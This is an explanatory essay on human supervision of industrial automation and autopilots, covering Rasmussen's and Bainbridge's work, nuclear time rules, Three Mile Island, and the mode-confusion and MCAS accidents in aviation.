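The technicians also followed what Rasmussen called the way of least resistance. As soon as a measurement pointed to a smaller part of the equipment for which they had a familiar routine, they turned to that part. After this "point of no return", they ignored other information in the same measurement, even when they had plainly recorded it. Rasmussen expected control-room operators under time pressure to do the same.

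It is harder to find out how operators themselves search, because the control-room recordings showed little of their reasoning. Rasmussen and Lind explain that when people are well adapted to their work, their behaviour mostly reflects the work. Their limits show when the adaptation fails, so the group turned to error reports.

*Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) describes a way of classifying errors. Some of its categories come from a preliminary analysis of 200 Licensee Event Reports, the standardised reports on incidents at American nuclear power plants. The analyst first finds the step of the decision ladder at which something went wrong, then asks how it went wrong, and looks separately for the cause.

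Many of the error categories involve misapplied habits. Operators may carry on with a routine when the situation has changed, or a well-practised routine may take over from the one they intended. They may act on a familiar sign although it is only part of the information in front of them. Other categories cover forgetting an isolated act, mixing up two alternatives, and reasoning about the plant but overlooking a side effect. The typical categories covered most of the 200 cases.

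Such reports are seriously limited as evidence about reasoning. They usually describe only the one decision that somebody regarded as the human error. Where an operator made several related mistakes, the analysts classified only the first, because a routine report doesn't contain enough information to explain what followed. Hollnagel and colleagues also put all errors of knowledge-based reasoning into one broad category, and hoped that sessions in training simulators would allow a finer division. The reports are therefore much stronger evidence of how habits displace reasoning than of how operators reason when they do.

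### A leaking tank

These figures are illustrative. The tank in the cooling plant has a floor area of 5 m² and delivers 10 litres of water a second to the vessel. A controller adjusts the inflow, up to 15 litres a second, to hold the water level at 2.0 m. At minute 0 the weld begins to leak, and the leak grows by 0.5 litres a second every minute.

| Minute | Leak (litres/s) | Delivery (litres/s) | Inflow (litres/s) | Level (m) |
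|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 1.99 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 1.70 |

For the first ten minutes, the controller replaces all the water that leaks out. At minute 10 the inflow reaches its limit, and over the next ten minutes the shortfall grows steadily from 0 to 5 litres a second, averaging 2.5. Over those 600 seconds the tank loses 1,500 litres, or 1.5 m³, which lowers the water by 0.3 m on a floor of 5 m².

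An operator who watches only the level sees nothing unusual for ten minutes, during which another 1,500 litres leak away. The level then falls by only 3 mm in the first minute. An alarm set at 1.9 m would sound shortly before minute 16, when the leak has reached almost 8 litres a second. The operator can't let more water in to compensate, because the inlet valve is already fully open. The operator may also look for the fault in the controller, since it is meant to hold the level steady.

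An operator who follows the controller compares the two flows at minute 2. The inflow is 11 litres a second and the delivery is 10. If the level is steady, they should be equal, so one litre a second is unaccounted for. Drift in the inflow meter would not explain why the controller has opened the valve further. Unless the supply pressure has dropped, more water is coming in, and it must be leaving somewhere other than the delivery.

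At minute 4 the gap is two litres a second, and the operator can see how fast it is growing. The inflow can rise by another three litres a second, but it is rising by half a litre a second every minute, so the controller will reach its limit in six minutes. The operator can use this time to try out countermeasures mentally. Cutting the delivery to 8 litres a second would delay the limit from minute 10 to minute 14. Whether the vessel can cope with less cooling is a question about the plant's purpose. If it can't, stopping the reaction would be safer. Someone also has to find the leak.

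The second operator knows what the controller measures, what it adjusts, how far it can adjust it, and why the level is kept steady. They don't need to know its equations. With this knowledge and a subtraction, they can predict a change in the level several minutes before the gauge shows it.

A real plant would make this harder. If the delivery kept changing or the meters were inaccurate, a gap of one litre a second at minute 2 might not stand out. The operator might also have fifty controllers to watch instead of one. A designer who had thought of leaks could install an alarm that compares the two flows, which would turn the operator's reasoning into a rule, but the operator would still have to reason about faults that have no alarm.

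### The theorems on controllers and models

From the tank example, one might conclude that anyone who controls or supervises a system must have a model of it. Hollnagel and Lind write that this has been proved for a good controller, citing a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. They add that it would be obvious without a proof, since a controller with no model couldn't predict anything or plan its actions.

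The tank example shows that the proof requires less than this suggests. Suppose the leak stays constant at one litre a second. A simple controller opens the valve in proportion to how far the level is below 2.0 m, so it can keep supplying the extra litre only if the level stays a little too low. An integral controller avoids this by adding up the gap over time. When the gap has closed, the sum remains and keeps the valve open by the right amount.

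If the leak grows steadily, a controller with only one sum lets the level settle slightly below 2.0 m, though the table treats this difference as too small to see. A controller that also adds up the first sum over time can remove the difference. The controller needs a part that can produce the same pattern as the disturbance, whether that is a constant flow or a steadily growing one.

Francis and Wonham proved a general version for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. If a controller eliminates the error in the long run, and still does so when the properties of the plant change slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. Engineers call this the internal model principle. The "model" in the tank's controller is a running total, which contains nothing about welds, pumps or the vessel.

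Conant and Ashby (1970) use the word "model" even more broadly. Their theorem implies that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and they call this fixed correspondence a model. A list of states with an action next to each would qualify, and so would an operator who follows such a list without understanding it.

A human supervisor may need much more than this, or sometimes less. The theorems concern a controller with a given goal and a given kind of disturbance, but operators are there partly to handle disturbances that nobody specified, and they may have to change the goal. They also supervise the tank together with its controller, so a model of the tank alone would not be enough to predict what happens at minute 10. But someone whose only job is to press a stop button when the level falls below 1.9 m needs no model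 of either.

A controller can also satisfy the theorems without being able to explain anything. Hollnagel and Lind make a similar point about the thermostat, which adapts to the temperature by fixed rules that it can't change. A controller that meets Francis and Wonham's conditions will keep opening its valve to replace water lost through a leak until the valve is fully open. To judge whether it should, the operator has to know where the water is going and what it is for.

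## Under what conditions can an operator follow an automated system?

The operator who caught the leak at minute 2 had minutes to spare before the tank was in trouble. The operator also knew what the flows had been doing, remembered how the controller worked, could check it with a subtraction, and knew what the water was for. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the same person looking at the same gauges might have been unable to judge whether to step in.

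Operators need these advantages to follow automated systems in general. Rasmussen argued that operators need to know what a system is for. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued for most of the other conditions in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Nuclear regulators have turned the need for time into a design rule.

### Enough time

After a fault in a nuclear power station, the automatic safety systems have to keep the reactor safe for about half an hour without anyone needing to start them, adjust them or switch them off. The current British version of this thirty-minute rule is in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide the Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors.

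The half hour gives operators time to find out what is happening. In *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, Lackman and Söderlund (2013) summarise the requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The delay should keep operators from jumping to a conclusion and intervening wrongly, and during it they must still be able to follow what the automatic safety functions are doing and what effect they have.

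Operators may also act during the half hour. ONR wants them to be able to start a safety function before the equipment does, or restore one that has failed. They should not be able to disable or weaken a correctly working safety system while a protection signal still requires the system to operate. This prevents many of the wrong overrides that worried Rasmussen and Goodstein, but it also makes an operator wait when they rightly believe the signal is false.

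ONR acknowledges that the thirty-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of the time operators need, which would differ for each event and plant. The rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they know what is going on. The rule makes designers provide safety systems with enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to work without operator action.

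Each plant therefore has to show that its operators have enough time. Suppose a fault begins at 12:00 and triggers an alarm at 12:01. Simulator trials show that operators need 18 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault and plan a response. They are ready at 12:19, but the safety analysis can't assume that they act before 12:31, half an hour after the alarm. The response takes 6 minutes, so it is complete at 12:37. If engineers calculate that the safety system must be running by 12:45, the operators have 8 minutes to spare. But if they need 42 minutes instead of 18 to plan the response, they finish at 12:49, which is too late. The designers then have to add a safeguard, such as a larger water tank or an automatic start.

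ONR counts the operator's thirty minutes from when the operator learns of the fault, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts them from the fault itself. Counting from the fault leaves the operator only twenty minutes if the instruments take ten to detect it. The thirty minutes also don't restart when something new happens later in the same event, although the operator may then have to rethink the diagnosis.

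Operators need less time to respond when the job is simple. ONR accepts that a crane driver may react safely in less than half an hour, because the driver is already controlling the load when something goes wrong, there are few possible faults to diagnose, and the response is always to stop.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering a time rule in 1978. NRC's *Item B-17* lists the failure rates its staff assumed in 1982 to estimate the rule's benefit. They assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. The staff acknowledged very large uncertainties in the estimate. The commission closed the item in 2000 without a new requirement because its staff thought that better training, plant-specific simulators, safety reviews of individual plants and symptom-based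 procedures had dealt with the concern. Rasmussen and Goodstein had expected symptom-based procedures to fail in rare events.

### Knowing what the process is doing now

Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. She doesn't report how common this was, and the resemblance to the half hour in the nuclear rule is probably a coincidence. These operators had a colleague still running the plant while they got to know its state, whereas an operator who has left the plant to automation has to do so after an alarm and diagnose a fault as well.

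Bainbridge called what operators acquire "working storage". It includes readings, but consists mostly of predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and will need again, including plans for what to do next. Similarly, a cook with four pans on the hob knows that the rice will be ready in four minutes, which ring has to be free by then, and that the sauce can wait. Someone who takes over from the cook doesn't know these things, even though they can see all four pans.

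People who control a process by hand build up this knowledge as they work. Those who only supervise automation have fewer decisions to remember. Bainbridge argued that if they suddenly have to act, they can act only on minimal information until they have had time to check the plant and think.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened, so telling operators to pay closer attention doesn't solve the problem. A traditional remedy is to make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system itself fails, and operators are unlikely to watch it closely if it has worked well for years.

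Automation doesn't always leave people less prepared. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse on pilots using an autopilot. The pilots reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. They reported planning more during emergencies in the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

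A trainer could check whether operators are up to date with the automation by stopping a simulator without warning and covering the screens. The operators would say what the automation was doing, what it would do in the next five minutes, and what they would do if it failed at that moment. The trainer could then resume the simulation to see whether they were right.

### Knowledge kept in use

Besides knowing a plant's present state, an operator has to know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge thought that people keep this knowledge only by using it. She asked her readers to think of a school subject they once passed an examination in and have not thought about since. Operators also need feedback to acquire the knowledge, and they won't understand or remember much classroom theory unless they practise with it.

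This problem may not have been obvious in the first automated plants, because former manual operators supervised them. Bainbridge mentions a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Operators also lose manual skill, which makes a plant harder to understand once they take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but one who is out of practice may make it oscillate around the target. If a gauge then gives an unexpected reading, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that a manual takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

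Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was "laughable". A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

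Better automation gives operators less practice in thinking about the process, because they have fewer alarms to deal with. The most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also worried that users may learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything obvious, because people remember information better if they have had to think about it. She offered this as speculation and cited no test of it in control rooms.

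Some operators keep in practice on their own initiative. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators took manual control at night unless managers were present.

A trainer could check whether operators' knowledge lasts by giving them a fault that was not in their recent exercises, then a different fault of similar difficulty six months later. If they do much worse the second time, they need to practise more often.

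### A method the operator can compare with their own

Operators may know the plant well and still not understand why the computer has chosen a certain action. Bainbridge therefore argued that when a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result can't trace back through the decision to find where the disagreement begins.

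In a 1985 report on cognitive task analysis, Rasmussen approached the same problem by starting from the operator's work. Cognitive task analysis means working out what mental steps a job requires and what a person has to know for each. He wanted designers to match the computer's strategy to the task the operator is working on.

Suppose cooling water is not reaching a vessel. The operator follows the pipe from the pump onward, looking for the point where the flow disappears. Two computers correctly identify a jammed valve, one by comparing 300 readings with stored patterns and the other by following the pipe in the same order as the operator. If the operator suspects the pump instead, only the computer that followed the pipe can show a reading from just downstream of the pump to establish whether the pump is at fault.

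A computer that uses the operator's method may miss what the operator misses, while a very different method can catch mistakes that a person would make. Designers may therefore want to use the unfamiliar method to find the fault and a more familiar one to explain it. The explanation has to be true of the decision the computer actually made, or the operator will be checking something other than that decision.

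Even a check that operators can carry out takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a study reported by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Designers can test whether a method is clear enough by mixing wrong decisions into a set of correct ones and asking operators to pick out the wrong ones in the time they would have on duty. Operators should also explain what is wrong with each, since someone who rejects every surprising decision would catch many errors but also overrule many correct actions.

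### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge argued that for some computers no operator could pass such a test. Designers automate a task because the automatic system does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether the system is working properly.

If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, take more dimensions into account and apply more exact criteria. If a computer adjusts a plant every two seconds using 200 measurements, an operator who needs one second to read each measurement takes 200 seconds to read them all, and the computer makes 100 more decisions in that time. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly.

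The operator can only judge in general terms whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, there is no obvious reason to prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, but it matters less than it may seem. Engineers can test beforehand whether a computer follows its rules, and a second computer can keep checking while the plant runs. Rasmussen wanted an operator mainly for when the computer follows its rules but the rules are wrong.

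The second half has exceptions. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer is easy. A computer that is better than the operator on average may also be wrong in a particular case because it lacks a measurement of something the operator knows, such as that a repair crew is working inside a duct.

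Bainbridge's argument that the operator can only agree with the computer or guess holds when the operator has neither an easy check nor any extra knowledge. People may also guess at bad moments. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's finding that operators let the computer assign most tasks when the load was light, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy.

### Access to the designer's reasons

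If the automation's method is clear, the operator can understand how it reached a decision. To judge whether that decision is right for the current situation, the operator must also know what the designer wanted to achieve. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore asked that operators be given the reasons behind the design.

An international group of expert engineers reached a similar conclusion in the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992). They thought users increasingly needed to understand how automation operates, and needed even more to know its purpose. Users should also know what it achieves when it works normally, how it fails, and what to do when it does.

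Knowing the designer's reasons is not enough to follow an automated system, because the real plant differs from everyone's idea of it. The group distinguished the plant as built from the pictures that designers, analysts and operators have of it, all of which contain errors and omissions. No two operators have exactly the same picture. An operator may know why a designer chose pump B but not that someone later connected it to a different power supply.

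An inspector could check this condition by choosing an interlock and asking the operators on duty what it protects, what the designer assumed, and when it would be safe to bypass it. The inspector should then look for the same answers in the company's records, because the company can't teach them to anyone if the records don't contain them.

### Automation with no human backstop

More practice or better records can fix some of these failures, but no training will enable a person to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in two seconds. For faults that need a response that quickly, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic one, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

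She thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward solution when stopping is simple and cheap. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. When a failure allows less time, operators may be able to gain some with responses they have practised until they are automatic. Designers have to be sure that the practice covers every category of failure.

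The IAEA group drew a more general rule that, if possible, an automated task should not go back to a person when the automation fails. Designers usually automated the task because it was beyond human capacity, so a person will be a poor substitute, and a person's skills also deteriorate with disuse. The group called dumping a load of tasks on an unsuspecting operator "a prime example of poor design".

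Yet the group wanted to keep operators in the plant, because its members thought human flexibility was indispensable in severely abnormal conditions, when nobody can be sure how the plant will behave. They saw the future operator as a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected. So when an automatic pump controller fails, a second controller should take over the pump while the operator considers whether the plant needs that pump.

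This division is harder to make in an emergency than on paper. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden sent a surge of current into the plant. Lackman and Söderlund report that the reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several backup power units, and two of the four diesel generators did not start automatically. Signals from the reactor stopped reaching the control room, and the operators could not see the positions of the control rods. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand. The investigators concluded that if all four generators had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours, the core would most likely have melted.

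In 1989, a turbine failure at Vandellos in Spain caused an explosion and a fire that melted the compressed-air pipes. Most of the valves ran on compressed air, but each also had a hand wheel. The temperature came within 5 °C of the point at which the plant could have lost all cooling, and the staff restored heat removal the next day.

Lackman and Söderlund chose these cases because people had saved the situation, so they can't show how often that happens. The cases are good evidence for keeping trained people and hand-operated equipment, but weaker evidence that operators must be able to follow automatic decisions, because in both cases the automation had lost power and the staff did not have to judge its decisions.

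Operators can take over only if they notice that the automation has failed. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to detect. The IAEA group wanted them to fail gradually, so that operators don't suddenly have to take over a task they have rarely practised. Designers can meet both aims by making the system signal a failure immediately but give up its functions slowly.

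### Judging results instead of the process

An operator who can't follow how a computer makes decisions may still be able to judge the results. Operators could use the results to judge whether decisions are "acceptable", as Bainbridge put it. She similarly recommended that computers designed to catch operators' mistakes check the effects of actions, unless the actions must follow a specific order, because checking effects doesn't require assumptions about the operator's strategy.

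The same reasoning applies when a person checks a computer. An operator can check that a vessel is staying cool without knowing how the computer chose the pumps. The check still works if engineers replace the computer's program, and it can reveal a mistake even when every step of the program seems sensible. It also takes much less time than going through 200 measurements.

ONR relies on checks of this kind during the first half hour after a fault. If a safety case depends on operators to support a safety system in that time, they need a clear and direct indication that plant conditions have required the system to act and whether it has operated correctly. They also need to know whether conditions have gone beyond what it can handle.

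Operators who judge only results get less warning. In the leaking tank, the controller's intended result was a steady level, and the level stayed steady for ten minutes while the leak grew. Checking results gives no warning at all if the first visible result is an explosion.

Operators also have to know what the right result is. In a batch process, the target temperature may be 80 °C in the second hour and 60 °C in the third, so a reading of 70 °C would be too low in the second hour and too high in the third. For rare events, there may be no result to judge. If a safety system has not had to act for ten years, its lack of failures in that time does not show that it can act when needed.

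Checking results is therefore a reasonable substitute when they appear early enough to correct and the operator knows what they should be at that moment. The operator's measurement should also come from a different sensor than the one the automation uses, since one broken sensor could give both a wrong reading.

### Slower and simpler automation

Designers can also choose automation that people can follow. Bainbridge defended this choice for cases in which an operator must monitor the details of decisions, and accepted that it might be less efficient. The IAEA group also recommended simple automation where possible.

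Making an automated system easier to follow may sacrifice some safety as well as efficiency. To make automation more reliable, engineers duplicate equipment and use several different techniques for the same job, so that one flaw can't disable everything. The IAEA group warned that mixing techniques makes a system harder to understand and maintain. But a designer who leaves out a backup channel to keep the system simple is relying on operators to catch the failures that channel would have caught.

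Plants can avoid some of this conflict by deciding how much to automate each function. At a Swedish nuclear power station that Lackman and Söderlund visited, nearly all safety functions were fully automatic and operators could hardly intervene in them. For ordinary operation, the station avoided unnecessary automation so that its operators would not become passive or trust the equipment too much. It still automated tasks such as starting a turbine, because the number of steps and amount of information overloaded people.

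### Tests for each condition

| Condition | Test | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Time operators on a simulator from alarm to completed action | They finish after the plant's deadline |
| Knowledge of the present state | Stop the simulator without warning and ask what the automation will do next | They can name the last alarm but can't predict the next five minutes |
| Knowledge kept in use | Set an unfamiliar fault, then a different one six months later | They do much worse the second time |
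| A comparable method | Mix wrong decisions with correct ones | They miss the wrong ones, or reject correct ones that look odd |
| The designer's reasons | Ask what an interlock protects and when bypassing it would be safe | They know only what it blocks |

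## Why do automated systems so often leave their operators unable to follow?

To predict what automation will do next, operators have to know what it is doing now, and much automation gives little sign of that. Andersson (2014), in *Representing human-automation challenges*, describes automation in process plants as an often complex intermediary that can hide the plant's workings from operators. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from accidents. The best-documented cases involve pilots, because aviation authorities investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their findings.

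### Automation that compensates silently

The controller of the leaking tank held the water level steady until its valve was fully open, so an operator watching only the level learned of the leak late. An autopilot can hide a fault in the same way. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right, and the autopilot kept increasing its correction to the left. The crew had noticed the engine trouble and were starting to deal with it when the autopilot reached the limit of its correction. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

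According to Strauch, a former accident investigator who took part in the inquiry, the investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the flight instruments properly. They thought he could probably have avoided the dive by switching off the autopilot and flying by hand as soon as the engine lost power, as all pilots learn to do.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that crews lost touch with their aircraft because the autopilot gave them poor feedback. Many people at the time attributed the resulting accidents to too much automation, which they thought left crews with nothing to do.

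He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands over control, either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain has stopped flying in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep correcting more and more would probably wonder aloud what was happening. Even if the first officer didn't know the cause, the remark would get the captain to look for it.

Norman found something close to this in a report a captain filed in 1987. The flight engineer had noticed that the fuel in one wing tank was dropping, although the engines were supposed to be drawing from a different tank. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the aircraft was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been correcting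 for the missing weight, so when the first officer disconnected it, the plane began to roll.

In principle the crew could have seen this earlier, because the autopilot steers by turning the same wheel the pilots use. In *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, Norman describes watching a crew fly a re-creation of the leak in a NASA simulator. The wheel drifted slowly to the right, but neither pilot noticed, even though one had clipped a chart to the wheel and had to turn his head to read it. Simulated turbulence kept moving the wheel a little in both directions, and the pilots were busy. Norman saw the drift, but he was looking for it and had no other tasks.

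Norman used the 1979 crash of a commuter plane on Cape Cod to show that silence can leave people unable to follow what is happening even without automation. The captain was incapacitated during the landing and may already have been dead. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. The captain was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign a quiet collapse during simulated approaches. In a quarter of these simulations the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

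These cases make a good argument that a silent partner, human or machine, is dangerous, but they don't show that lack of feedback is the whole problem. Norman had not yet tested his two thought experiments in a real study, and a first officer flying by hand differs from an autopilot in more ways than how much each communicates.

Norman also admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that comments as a good colleague does. A programmer could easily write a warning for an unusual wheel position or for fuel leaving the wrong tank, but the next fault would involve some other system. Giving every instrument its own alarm doesn't work either, because the alarms come to irritate crews. He concluded that automation was stuck at an awkward level of intelligence, able to take over a task but not to alert people when the task was becoming abnormal. He thought designers should make it either more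 or less intelligent.

### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

Displays can also mislead operators by showing what the automation has ordered instead of what has happened. At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied water to the steam generators failed. The steam generators normally carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in its cooling system rose until a relief valve opened. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds later (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*).

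Until then, the safety equipment had mostly worked. When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and they didn't heed other signs that it was open. The reactor lost water for more than two hours.

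The plant's owner had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. So someone had recognised that operators needed to know the valve's position, but the light showed the state of a signal instead. The signal matches the position when the valve works, so the light was unreliable only when the valve failed, which was when operators needed it.

A second reading made the mistake worse. As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level. The gauge therefore read high while the reactor was losing water, and Frederick, one of the operators, misjudged this reading. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the operators did not replace the escaping water.

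An operator who knew that the water was boiling could have made sense of the gauge. The President's Commission found that the operators were generally familiar with the idea of boiling but had never had specific training in its dangers. The company believed that boiling had also occurred in the incident a year earlier, but had not emphasised the hazard to them. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve also did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

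Misleading displays were only part of the problem. Emergency pumps had started to supply the steam generators, and fourteen seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But somebody had left a valve closed on each of the two pipes, so no water was getting through. *Physics Today*, a magazine of the American Institute of Physics, quotes the Commission's finding that two lights correctly showed the valves closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes. Displays need to be accurate, but operators can still miss an accurate display among everything else in the room.

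Part of the reactor core melted. Marsh lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of 973 million dollars.

### The same control under different rules

Much automation has several modes, in which the same equipment follows different rules. A phone in silent mode, for example, receives calls without ringing. Its owner may miss a call because they forgot the phone was in silent mode, or because they didn't know that silent mode also applies to calls from family. Rosenkrans (2008) quotes a definition of mode confusion that covers both mistakes. A flight crew may believe the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in, or may know the mode but not fully understand how the automation behaves in it. A clearer mode label would help only with the first mistake.

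Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots understood and kept track of a flight management system, a computer that can guide an airliner along a programmed route. One study drew on pilots' experience of operating the system. The other was an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated flight containing events that tested both abilities.

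Pilots became proficient in standard operations through training and time on the job. But Sarter and Woods found that even pilots with considerable flying experience had trouble tracking what the system was doing in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how it worked. Rasmussen had thought that in a manually controlled plant, experience soon replaces the designer's instructions. The pilot results suggest that this is less true of automation with rarely used modes, since a pilot may fly for years without encountering one of them. Sarter and Woods attributed some of the difficulty to opaque displays, though their results don't separate the effect of the displays from that of training.

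A mode change contributed to the crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in July 2013. One of the pilots reduced the engine thrust by hand, and the autothrottle, which adjusts thrust, responded by entering a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. A display changed slightly to show the new mode, but there was no sound, and the pilots thought that the autothrottle was holding their speed. The crew noticed their low speed only seconds before the aircraft hit the edge of the runway, and three people died. Strauch reports that Boeing had not told its customers that speed control could end in this way, and that neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew.

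Strauch compares this crash with two earlier ones in which the autothrottle really was faulty. A DC-10 ran off a runway in New York in 1984 after landing 30 knots too fast. In 2009 a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots although its pilots had selected 144, and crashed, killing nine people. In all three cases the crew had left speed to the automation and stopped checking it. To the pilots, a change in the automation's rules looked much like a fault.

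Switching off the automation and taking over can fail when the operator doesn't understand what it is doing, as the officers of one cruise ship showed. The captain and another senior officer had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. Alarms sounded because it was turning too sharply, so they raised the steering limit to silence them, which allowed the rudder to move even further.

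About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed the watch to the second mate, who didn't know about these settings. When the turns got worse, he took manual control, as operators learn to do, but his steering made the swings larger. The ship tilted 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. The navigation system had followed its rules throughout. The second mate couldn't work out what was wrong with the steering while also learning how the ship responded when he steered it himself.

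### A function the pilots had never heard of

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not have checked which mode the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was in, because they didn't know the aircraft had it. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was high, the engines produced extra lift that made it easier to pull the nose up further. Regulations require the opposite, that pilots must pull harder as the nose rises, so Boeing added the MCAS software. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

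During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

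In March 2016 Boeing asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing expected MCAS to operate only in extreme conditions that airline pilots would rarely meet. It also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX as similar as possible to older 737s. According to the committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

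On 29 October 2018, the left angle sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from takeoff in Jakarta. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

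A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before with the same fault. They didn't know about MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit they switched off the electric motor that turned the stabiliser and reached their destination. This suggests that operators can sometimes stop automation without understanding it, if they know a response that works whatever the cause. But others got little warning from the flight, because the crew could not report a function they had never heard of.

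Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots to use those switches, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of sensor failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. By then pilots had a name for the function and a procedure to follow, but less guidance on how its effects would interact with speed and manual control.

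Boeing assumed during certification that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore did not face the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the Lion Air crew had to interpret at the same time.

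The nuclear rule gives operators half an hour after an alarm before they have to act. Pilots near the ground don't have that long, so MCAS should either have handled a broken sensor without their help or have been designed so that they could stop it with a practised response. Assuming that pilots would react within four seconds meant relying on them to make up for a design they had not been told about.

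### Attention and skill when nothing happens

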